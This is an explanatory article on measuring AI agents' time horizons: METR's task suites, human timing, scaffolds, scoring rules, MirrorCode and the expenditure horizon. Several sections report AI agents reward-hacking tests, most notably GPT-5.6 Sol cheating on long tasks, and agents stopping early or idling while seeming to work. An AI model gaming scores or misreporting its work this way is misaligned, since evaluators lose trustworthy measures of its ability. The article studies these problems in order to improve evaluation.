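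The designers also have to keep the tasks out of training data, or they risk the contamination that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. METR withholds most of its tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well models do without written reasoning, used the public part of HCAST, which has 11 of the full benchmark's 78 task families. METR also requires companies serving a model to keep no data from the private tasks. According to its results page, METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small development set so that nobody tunes an agent on the tasks that determine the agent's horizon. But because most of the tasks are private, outsiders can't check them for the kind of faults that OpenAI's auditors found in public ones.

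### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with a larger version, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. All the new tasks were HCAST tasks that were not in the first suite and had since passed METR's quality checks.

METR also revised 53 tasks. It changed the definition of 27, the estimate of human time for 13, and both for another 13. Some tasks had confusing descriptions or errors in their scoring programs, and others were easy to reward-hack, which means getting a passing score without doing the intended work. In all, METR changed or dropped 68 of its original tasks (40%), even though the suite's makers had tested every task on people. This suggests that the first version of any such suite will need repairs.

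The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

The new mix of tasks also changed the results. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of these changes to the tasks and to chance, and a small part to a switch in the software that runs the tests. It thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Since the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress looked faster than before.

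METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated, even with its additional long tasks. Newsroom America reported that METR's November 2026 update adds far longer tasks.

### Why tasks of several days are scarce

*You're gonna need a bigger boat* asked why METR, which has the money, did not simply add more long tasks. LawrenceC, who works at METR, answered that METR was working on it, but that long tasks are hard to make and money is only part of the problem.

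Making and timing tasks still takes a lot of work. In another reply to the post, a commenter estimates that the human timings for HCAST and RE-Bench, which are incomplete, took several researcher-years. The commenter expects making and timing tasks to get exponentially harder as the tasks get longer. A skilled person needs one working day for an eight-hour task but ten for a two-week task, and is more likely to give up on the longer one. To get several successful timings for each of twenty tasks of that length, METR would have to employ people for years.

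Longer tasks are also harder to specify. A fair test puts everything the solver needs into the instructions and files, which is easy for a ten-minute bug fix. But over two weeks of ordinary work, people rely on what they know about the product and the customers, and they ask colleagues when something is unclear. According to the same reply, most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. A designer who insists on self-contained tasks is therefore choosing from an unusual minority of long projects.

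A long task should also be more than several short ones in a row. One sceptic argues that a 16-hour task is basically two eight-hour tasks put together. METR's rule that a task must not split into independent pieces excludes the most obvious cases, but the designer still has to find work in which the second day depends on what happened on the first.

Someone or something then has to check the result. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, reviewed more than 1,500 papers on long-running agents and found that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer. If an agent fails a five-minute task, there is little else to learn about the attempt. If it fails a two-week task, it may have misread the first instruction or missed one detail on the last day, and it scores zero either way.

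### MirrorCode: rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode is a public attempt to get around these problems. Epoch AI and METR developed it together, and METR helped pay for it. Rein announced preliminary results in April 2026 (*MirrorCode*, 2026), and the full launch followed in June (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

In each task, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for cryptography and compression. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original that it can run on any input but not read. It has no internet access.

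To score the result, Epoch AI copies the agent's code to a separate environment without the original program, so the new code can't call the old. It then runs hundreds or thousands of tests and compares the output with the original's, character for character. On average, 34% of these tests are new to the agent, so it can't pass by storing a list of answers. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test. Epoch AI also instructed agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded with the current version of the scaffold.

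The best-known result concerns gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and gives an estimate of 2 to 17 weeks for an engineer without AI. The model's best version passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so strictly speaking it failed. The human estimate is also very rough, with an upper end 8.5 times its lower end, or about three doublings of a time horizon. Still, even two weeks is much longer than any task in METR's first suite.

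At the launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the tested models reliably rebuilt small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest ones. When a model failed, it usually still passed at least 90% of the tests. The 19-day run in the article's title was an attempt at one of the largest tasks and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's current ranking leaves out the small programs and allows seven days per attempt, so its scores are not comparable with those from the launch.

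The original programs are open-source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for memorization and found that models rebuilt several programs they did not seem to have memorized and failed to rebuild some that they seemed to have memorized. It concludes that memorization may have contributed to the results but was not the main cause.

MirrorCode solves the problems of specifying a task and checking the result by using a finished program for both. The agent can run the original to find out within seconds what its own program should do. Very few real projects come with a working copy of the thing to be built. LawrenceC conceded in April that MirrorCode had turned out less representative than METR's existing tasks and that models seemed to have partly saturated it while it was still in development. Its results therefore support a claim about one kind of long task,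 in which the goal is fixed and the agent can test its work as often as needed.

### METR's list of differences from real work

Shorter tasks have some of the same limits. Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their suite and real work:

- A program scores every task. This restricts the form of the answer and leaves out work whose quality is a matter of judgement.
- The agent works alone. It never has to coordinate with other agents or compete against them.
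- Resources are seldom scarce. No SWAA task and few HCAST tasks require the agent to be careful with something limited.
- Single mistakes rarely ruin a task, apart from submitting too early. In a chess game, by contrast, one blunder can decide the result. METR avoided such tasks partly to save money on human timings.
- The environment usually stays as it is until the agent changes it.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses this list to criticize the whole project. He argues that the tasks are so contrived that success on them provides almost no evidence about whether AI could soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

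METR rated its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make work messy, including those on its list. At the same task length, models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier ones. This is reasonable evidence that progress isn't confined to the tidiest tasks. But even the messiest tasks in the suite are scored automatically and involve no other agents, so they can't show whether the trend continues in work without these simplifications. Kwa and colleagues say that progress on such work may be much slower.

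### A recipe for a small suite

A company or research group can build a small suite from its own work. There is no accepted standard for how many tasks it needs, but GPT-5's results near its horizon (a third of tasks always passed, a third always failed, a third mixed) give a starting point. If GPT-5 passed the mixed ones half the time, the standard error of its success rate on n tasks with k runs each is

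√((1/6 + 1/(12k)) / n).

With 20 tasks, this gives 11 percentage points for one run per task, 10 for three runs and 9.5 for six. With 40 tasks and one run each, it gives 8. New tasks therefore help more than repeats, though they also cost far more to make. Three runs per task are enough to show which tasks have mixed results. On these assumptions, a modest suite could look like this:

| Band | Time a person needs | Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error near 50% |
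|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 12 | 3 | 13 points |
| Hours | 2 to 8 hours | 20 | 3 | 10 points |
| Days | 2 to 5 working days | 12 | 3 | 13 points |

Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises within the first band, so there is little reason to divide it further.

1. Write down what work the suite should represent and how to choose the tasks, before running any model. Without a fixed rule, later additions can shift the results, as they did in Time Horizon 1.1.
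2. Collect tasks from as many different projects as possible. Where several are variations on one idea, weight each by 1/√n.
3. For each task, prepare instructions, starting files and a scoring program. For the days band, look for work with a finished version to compare against, as in MirrorCode, or with a score that people can improve for a fixed time, as in RE-Bench.
4. Have someone who did not write the task complete it from the instructions alone, and record the time. If nobody can do this for a task in the days band, mark its length as an estimate.
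5. Set aside two or three extra tasks per band for a pilot with one weak and one strong model. Read the full records of these runs. Look for passes that came from gaming the score and for failures caused by a faulty test, then check the main tasks for the same faults.
6. Run the main suite with a budget that suits the length of the tasks. Epoch AI notes that many coding benchmarks stop at $1 to $10 per task, even when a person would need weeks. At the price of the gotree run, 36 runs in the days band would cost about $9,000.
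7. Keep the tasks private, and use only model providers that agree not to retain the data.

A band of tasks is too easy for a model that passes more than about 90% of its runs in that band. At that rate, an attempt gives only about a third of the information it would give at a 50% pass rate, so any new tasks should be longer. A few of the easy tasks are worth keeping because a sudden failure on them usually means the scaffold is broken.

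A success rate below about 10% may mean that a band is too hard, but other explanations should be ruled out first. If runs keep ending at the token limit, the budget is too small. If people also fail from the same instructions, the task is probably unclear. If the scoring program gives partial scores, they can show whether a stronger model gets further than a weaker one when both fail.

If a model does better on tasks that take people days than on tasks that take hours, some of the longer tasks may have appeared in its training data, or their estimated lengths may be wrong. If neither problem is present and the model passes well over half of the days-long tasks, the suite's tasks are too short to give more than a lower bound on its time horizon.

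## Timing how long each task takes a person

METR measures the length of most of its tasks by hiring people to do them and timing each attempt. It calls these people baseliners and each attempt a baseline. Kwa and colleagues report that METR used more than 800 baselines for the first suite, totaling 2,529 hours.

### Who does the tasks, and under what rules

The baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. Witkin notes that 140 people made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, and that METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts.

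A baseliner generally gets the same instructions and tools as an AI agent. On HCAST, people also work in the same software environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio so that reviewers can check for cheating. METR discards attempts that used forbidden AI tools, but it let people use language models on RE-Bench, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026), a blog post that applies METR's method to another benchmark. Every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours regardless, so this help could only have raised the score that agents have to match.

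METR asks people to finish as quickly as they can and ties part of their pay to speed. According to Witkin, they earn $50 to $100 an hour, plus two bonuses. Someone earning $80 an hour on a task that takes baseliners two hours on average would get an $80 bonus for completing it, which is half the hourly rate for those two hours. If they were also the fastest, they would get a further $160, which is the full rate for the same two hours.

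The SWAA questions take only seconds, so METR staff answered them in a web app built for precise timing. The clock stops as soon as they choose an answer. People get one selection on multiple-choice questions, to prevent guessing, but can keep trying fill-in questions until they succeed or skip. METR timed each multiple-choice question four times and each fill-in question three times.

### From several timings to one length

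Suppose three people complete a task in 24, 60 and 150 minutes. The two usual averages give different lengths:

- Arithmetic mean: (24 + 60 + 150) / 3 = 78 minutes
- Geometric mean: ∛(24 × 60 × 150) = 60 minutes

METR uses the geometric mean, which compares times by their ratios. The middle time was 60 minutes. The slowest person took 2.5 times as long and the fastest took 1/2.5 of that time, so the two cancel out. The arithmetic mean gives the slowest person more weight, because their time was 90 minutes above the middle and the fastest person's was only 36 minutes below it.

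The geometric mean suits the data because people's times differ by large factors. In a March 2026 analysis, METR modelled each timing as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and the model fitted reasonably well. About 80% of single timings were within a factor of three of the true length. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of three timings would be within a factor of about 1.8 about 80% of the time. The geometric mean also matches METR's success curve, which uses the logarithm of human time, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms.

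The choice of mean has a modest effect on the results. Arithmetic means would make the average times about 25% longer, according to METR's note on the limits of the method.

### Failed attempts

METR averages only the successful attempts. On HCAST, 286 of about 460 attempts succeeded and passed METR's checks. If a fourth person gave up on the task above after three hours, METR would ignore that attempt and still count the task as 60 minutes long. But if that person would have needed at least three hours to finish, the geometric mean of all four times would be at least 79 minutes. Dropping failures therefore makes tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the models' horizons.

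METR says it drops failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another blog post, fits a success curve to human attempts, including failures, as well as to model attempts. It defines a model's horizon as the task length up to which the model is more reliable than people. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But if METR is right about why people failed, the human curve is too low, and models appear to beat people on tasks where they may not.

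### Newcomers and maintainers

Baseliners know the field but not the particular project, so they have to work out things that people on the project already know. Someone who maintains a software package can often guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, knows where to look in the code, and knows whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair.

METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a small set of issues from its own internal repositories. The agents did about as well on these issues as their success curves predicted when METR used the contractors' times as the task lengths, but worse than predicted when it used the maintainers' times.

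If those ratios held across METR's suite, a one-hour task would take someone who knew the code between about 3 and 12 minutes. METR therefore says its two-hour tasks are best understood as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employer comparing an AI system with experienced staff should expect a much shorter horizon. METR's times are more relevant for a job that would otherwise go to a freelancer.

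The sample is small and comes from one organisation, so the exact ratios may not apply elsewhere. But even the low end of the range is much larger than the effect of choosing a different average.

### Tasks that nobody timed

When nobody has attempted a task, or nobody has succeeded under the proper conditions, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. The estimates draw on quality-control runs, which follow looser rules, and on the times for similar tasks. In the first suite, METR estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks.

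Task times are most often estimated rather than measured for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the best models. METR had timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the first suite, and on only 5 of 31 in Time Horizon 1.1.

METR checked its estimates against timings it later obtained for some of the same tasks. About 80% of these estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Some estimates are plainly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) pointed out that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of a task abstractapplic had written and 10 hours for the hard version.

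Even if these errors are random, they don't cancel out among the longest tasks, since some of those tasks are in that group only because someone overestimated their length. METR therefore thinks most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than stated, which would make the horizons of the strongest models too long. Because METR can't remove the errors, it tested their effect by adding more random errors to the task lengths, and the best models' 50% horizons tended to rise. Extrapolating backwards to lengths without errors suggested that these horizons should be about 30% lower, although METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

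### Letting AI models estimate the times

Timing people is expensive, so some researchers have asked AI models to estimate how long tasks would take a person. WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, and its creator could not afford to pay people to do them. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses estimates from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4. Each model estimated how long a median AI researcher without AI help would need to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on each task. The models received detailed task descriptions and, where available, examples of code that had reached various scores.

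The models' estimates for the same task sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's creator estimated the times for three tasks before looking at the models' answers. These estimates were about a third of the models' at the 25% score and about an eighth at the 95% score. Nobody has timed people on these tasks, so we don't know whose estimates were closer.

With AI estimates of how long the tasks take people, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML, compared with the 12 hours METR found on its own tasks. If the AI estimates are scaled to match those of WeirdML's creator, the horizons become three to eight times shorter. The doubling time changes much less, from 4.8 to 5.7 months.

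METR has also tried AI estimates, in a study of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the human work behind each improvement, and also interviewed two of the most active contributors. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, which is encouraging, but METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. An average over 82 improvements could be about right even if many individual estimates are wrong, whereas calculating a time horizon requires a reasonable estimate for each task.

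### Witkin's criticism of the sample

Witkin considers the human timings a more serious problem than the artificial tasks. He argues that a small group recruited from METR's own network can't represent software engineers, let alone people in general. He says there are about three timings per task, many of them from the same people. (Tasks with any timings have between three and four on average.) He also objects to paying participants by the hour, because people who work slowly earn more.

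The bonuses partly offset this incentive. In the example above, an extra hour of work pays $80, while being fastest pays $160. But someone who doesn't expect to be fastest has less reason to hurry. If people did work slowly, METR's task lengths and horizons are too long.

In its January 2026 note, METR does not mention Witkin but concedes some of his points. It says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners, and that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. METR thought it most important to use the same conventions throughout. Replying to abstractapplic in 2025, Thomas Kwa wrote that good tasks are very expensive to create, so METR made as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. Timing people also adds to the expense. At the hourly rates Witkin gives, 2,529 hours would cost roughly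 $126,000 to $253,000 before bonuses.

Some defenders of METR's graph reply that other benchmarks show similar trends. Witkin answered one of them in a comment at Transformer, which published his article. He said that annotators guessed many of the task times in those benchmarks, and that the benchmarks share other flaws with METR's, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Witkin is right that these timings can't show how long an average engineer would take. This limits what a horizon of, say, two hours can mean. It matters less for comparing models, because METR uses the same task lengths for all of them.

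### Why the trend is more reliable than the horizons

If METR's baseliners are slow and every task length is twice what it should be, every horizon is also doubled, but the doubling time doesn't change. For example, if two models released 14 months apart have measured horizons of one hour and four hours, their correct horizons are 30 minutes and two hours. Either way, the horizon has doubled twice in 14 months, so the doubling time is seven months.

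The same holds for any constant error. An exponential trend has the form

log₂ h = a + x/D

where h is the horizon, x is the release date in months and D is the doubling time. If all human times are too long by a factor c, the measured trend is

log₂(c·h) = (a + log₂ c) + x/D

The line moves up by log₂ c, but its slope, 1/D, stays the same.

The doubling time does change if the error grows with task length. METR argues in its note that the effect on the long-run trend would be small, because its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks were overestimated by a factor of two relative to the shortest, and the error grew steadily in between, the true range would be 12.3 doublings, and a measured doubling time of seven months would really be about 7.6 months.

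The same error matters much more over a shorter period. In the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the measured horizon rose from about one hour to 12 hours, or 3.6 doublings. If the 12 hours should be six, there were only 2.6 doublings, and the doubling time was 4.6 months instead of 3.3. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised the concern that, because most of the longer tasks have no timings, a systematic error in their estimated lengths could make the 2025 speed-up in progress look larger or smaller than it was.

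Outside analysts have often had to take METR's human times as given. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, for example, does so for lack of some of the raw data, and warns that its uncertainty ranges are too narrow as a result. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) instead treats the human times as uncertain. It allows for failed attempts, tasks with few timings and task lengths that METR estimated, and calculates how much each could change the horizons and the doubling time.

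The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

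The factor of 2.3 describes what would happen if METR's baseliners as a group were as unusual as one fairly fast or slow person. It is not evidence that they are. The reanalysis is a blog post, and AI wrote almost all of its code, so others need to check it. But its main result is what we would expect from the arithmetic above.

Stronger people may have done the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. If METR gave its longest tasks to its best engineers, or if only they succeeded, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical baseliner would need. Short tasks would not have this error, so the scale would understate the length of long tasks relative to short ones. The measured horizons of the strongest models would then be too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. Testing this requires data on who attempted which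 tasks, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

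## Running the agent and deciding whether it succeeded

Once every task has a length, METR runs an agent on the suite and counts how often it passes. The count depends on the model and on choices METR makes before and after the run. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of these choices changed the 50% time horizon from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

### Settings that come before the run

The evaluators have to choose a scaffold and its tools, a limit on tokens or time, and the number of attempts at each task.

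METR mostly uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent takes an action, gets the result and takes the next action. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, other copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action.

Companies have put much more work into their own scaffolds than METR has put into its scaffolds, so some readers suspected that METR was underrating the models. In February, METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on its task suite and resampled the results many times. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

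On SWE-bench in 2024, by contrast, the choice of scaffold changed GPT-4's score about tenfold. Newer models may need less help from the software around them. The commercial scaffolds are also designed for a user who checks in on the work, and METR's tests have no such user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help. In a task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of them in an automated script that failed to print the answers.

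METR had given Opus 4.5 eight million tokens per run and worried that Claude Code needed more. Raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues had also set their limits high enough that extra tokens no longer helped.

Such a plateau doesn't appear on every benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, varied the budget on seven benchmarks. Larger budgets added little to performance on two software engineering tests and a medical one. But on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and cybersecurity tasks, the budgets evaluators typically use left a meaningful part of the models' performance unmeasured.

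Evaluators sometimes keep the token budget low on purpose. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on its cap of 2.5 million tokens. The institute found that without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. A horizon measured under such a cap can still show which model is better, but it understates what the models can do with more tokens.

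A time limit only sets a maximum, because agents may stop early. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (*AgentTime*, 2026) asked three agents to work for stated periods on 222 tasks. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When they asked Fable to work 16 times as long on the same task, it worked 1.9 times as long. Agents that run for the requested time may also not work throughout. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that they reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then slept.

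### One attempt, several attempts, every attempt

METR averages the results of individual attempts. Other evaluators report the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in several attempts (often written pass@k, where k is the number of attempts), or the share that it passes every time.

How much these figures differ depends on whether failures come from chance or from the task itself. Take an agent like GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, where it always passes a third, always fails a third and gets mixed results on the rest. Suppose it passes the mixed ones half the time, and compare it with an imaginary agent that has a 50% chance of passing each task.

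| Measure | Agent like GPT-5 | Even chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average over single attempts | 50% | 50% |
| At least one pass in three attempts | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Three passes in three attempts | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| At least one pass in six attempts | 66.1% | 98.4% |
| Six passes in six attempts | 33.9% | 1.6% |

Both agents have the same success rate on tasks of this length. Given enough attempts, the imaginary agent solves nearly all of them, but the agent like GPT-5 never solves more than two thirds.

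Counting the best of several attempts makes sense when a computer can pick out the good one, as with a proof in Lean. METR cites AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding contests. It solved almost none of the problems with one attempt, over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million. Without an automatic check, someone has to choose among the results, and common methods such as a majority vote stop improving after several hundred attempts. If nobody will check the work, the share of tasks that the agent passes every time is more useful.

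Retries are cheap, but they help less than independent attempts would. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that a run on a task at a model's 50% horizon costs about 3% of what a person would cost. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent would need two attempts on average, so a success would cost about 6%. But a second attempt raises the GPT-5-like agent's success rate from 50% to 58%, rather than the 75% expected from independent attempts, and on a third of the tasks it would never succeed, however many times it retried.

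Benchmarks also differ in whether they let an agent correct itself within a run. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit repeatedly raised scores on all five benchmarks in their main set. Telling a model whether its answer was right helped most where the model could use that feedback to keep searching. Few real tasks provide such feedback, so a score that depends on it is hard to generalize to other work.

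### From a graded score to pass or fail

METR's success curve requires a pass or a fail for every run, but many tasks produce a graded score. The score required to pass also determines the task's length, which is the time a person needs to reach that score.

Suppose people optimising a program reach a score of 0.5 after two hours, 0.7 after five and 0.8 after eight, and an agent reaches 0.7. The agent has passed a two-hour task if the threshold is 0.5, but failed an eight-hour task if the threshold is 0.8. Either threshold is fair as long as the task's length is the time people take to reach that score. An evaluator who lowered the threshold to 0.5 and still called it an eight-hour task would overestimate the model's time horizon.

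Using a threshold discards information. An agent that scores 0.79 fails the eight-hour version just as an agent that scores 0.1 does, and Claude Opus 4.7 failed to rebuild gotree by one test in 2,001. METR describes an alternative, which is to keep the graded score and look up how long a person would need to reach it (five hours in the example). This method needs far fewer runs to distinguish between models. However, it requires human scores at many points in time, whereas a threshold requires only one, and it doesn't help with tasks where the answer is simply right or wrong.

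### Automatic tests against full review

A scoring program can only check what someone wrote a test for. METR (2025) examined how much this leaves out, using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks, and METR tested the agent's code with the maintainers' own tests, which the agent had not seen.

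The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. That is about what you would expect from its one-hour horizon on METR's main suite. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches in full, one per task, and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

Four of the 15 patches had passed all the tests. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other faults in code quality. One did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these patches acceptable, about a third of the time the maintainer had spent on the whole task. A strict reviewer would fail all four, even though much of the work was done.

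The study is small. If half of all patches that pass the tests were good enough to merge, four rejections out of four would still happen one time in 16. The reviewers who estimated the repair times were not the projects' maintainers, both projects have unusually high standards, and the agent used a basic scaffold.

When METR repeated the comparison in 2026 with SWE-bench patches, newer models and active maintainers, it found a figure of roughly one half. This figure is better founded than the 2025 figure of zero, and it suggests that the zero was due partly to bad luck and partly to strict reviewing.

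METR has since started to grade some work by hand. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes a task in which models design new tests of AI systems and METR's staff score the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful. That result needs to be compared with how the staff would score designs by people, since the maintainers in the SWE-bench study also rejected many patches written by people.

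### Runs in which the agent cheats

Besides the inadequate solutions that full review catches, some passing runs don't solve the task at all. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent raised its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods not allowed in the task. According to METR's results page, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, then several people check them and decide the scores.

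METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with ReAct. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
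| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, which would take about a year and a half even at a fast pace of one doubling every four months.

For example, suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, passing honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% if METR leaves them out and 70% if METR counts them as successes. These rates would put the task beyond the model's 50% horizon, exactly at it or well within it, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that matter most for its horizon, and its success rates on those tasks depend almost entirely on which rule METR uses.

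Each of the lower figures is defensible. A model that cheats has not done the work, so scoring the run as a failure makes sense for someone who wants to know what the agent will deliver. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible, in which case 11.3 hours understates its ability. Leaving the runs out avoids this problem only if the model cheats at random. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look better than it is. Excluding the runs also left METR with no data for several long tasks, so the upper end of the interval exceeds five working years.

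Counting cheating as success is harder to defend as a measure of useful work, but it shows how much a careless evaluator could overstate a horizon by missing cheating.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It says the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different result from the same model. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication, though METR says the review concerned confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

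### The expenditure horizon

A pass mark discards the graded score, and a fixed budget hides how the score grows with spending. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that keeps both. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below it the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the person's, the horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still keeps up:

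x* = sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest for which it had estimated human working times. Every contestant uses eight H100 graphics processors and has to reach the same accuracy. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR estimates that each 1% gain in speed takes 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The two contributors it interviewed had spent about 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated only 10 hours per 1% from the code, and METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58 to match what the contributors had reported. The two methods therefore agree partly because one was adjusted to fit the other. The 16-hour estimate also omits the work behind published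 ideas that contestants borrowed.

Six models then worked alone over five days on record 78, which dates from March 2026, with 32 graphics processors and up to $10,000 each. Agents often declare their work finished too early, so the scaffold prompted them to continue.

Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will seem to make progress even if none is a real improvement. METR reran the claimed improvements at least 40 times each. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

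Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon. It gained about 1.3% for $3,300, which matches what people would achieve for that sum at $2,500 per 1%. Its final gain was about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work should yield about 4%. Paying for a second run would not double the gain. METR compares agents to apple pickers who can reach only the low branches. They strip these quickly, and another picker of the same height finds little left.

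The contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He praised one change to how GPT-5.5 loaded the training data and described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected some changes because they were fitted too closely to the contest's accuracy target. The time horizons are based on the full gains, including those from changes he would reject.

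They also depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When human work is cheap, people overtake the agents before the agents have found their main improvements. Once human work is expensive enough for the agents to find them first, the horizon is roughly the agents' total gain in percent multiplied by what people's work costs per 1% gain, so it grows in proportion to that cost. The $14,400 horizon for Opus 4.8 is more than METR planned to spend on a run, so it depends on an assumption about how the curve continues. The speed gains of 1% and 1.5% are more reliable than the dollar figures because the human estimate is rough. By either measure, the agents contributed little compared with the $250,000 of human work that METR estimates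 went into the contest.

METR's setup may have understated the agents' ability. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its scaffold wasted much of that money. METR also counted the agents' computing costs but not the contestants', though the two contestants it interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records. METR doubts that a less wasteful scaffold would change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' progress had levelled off.

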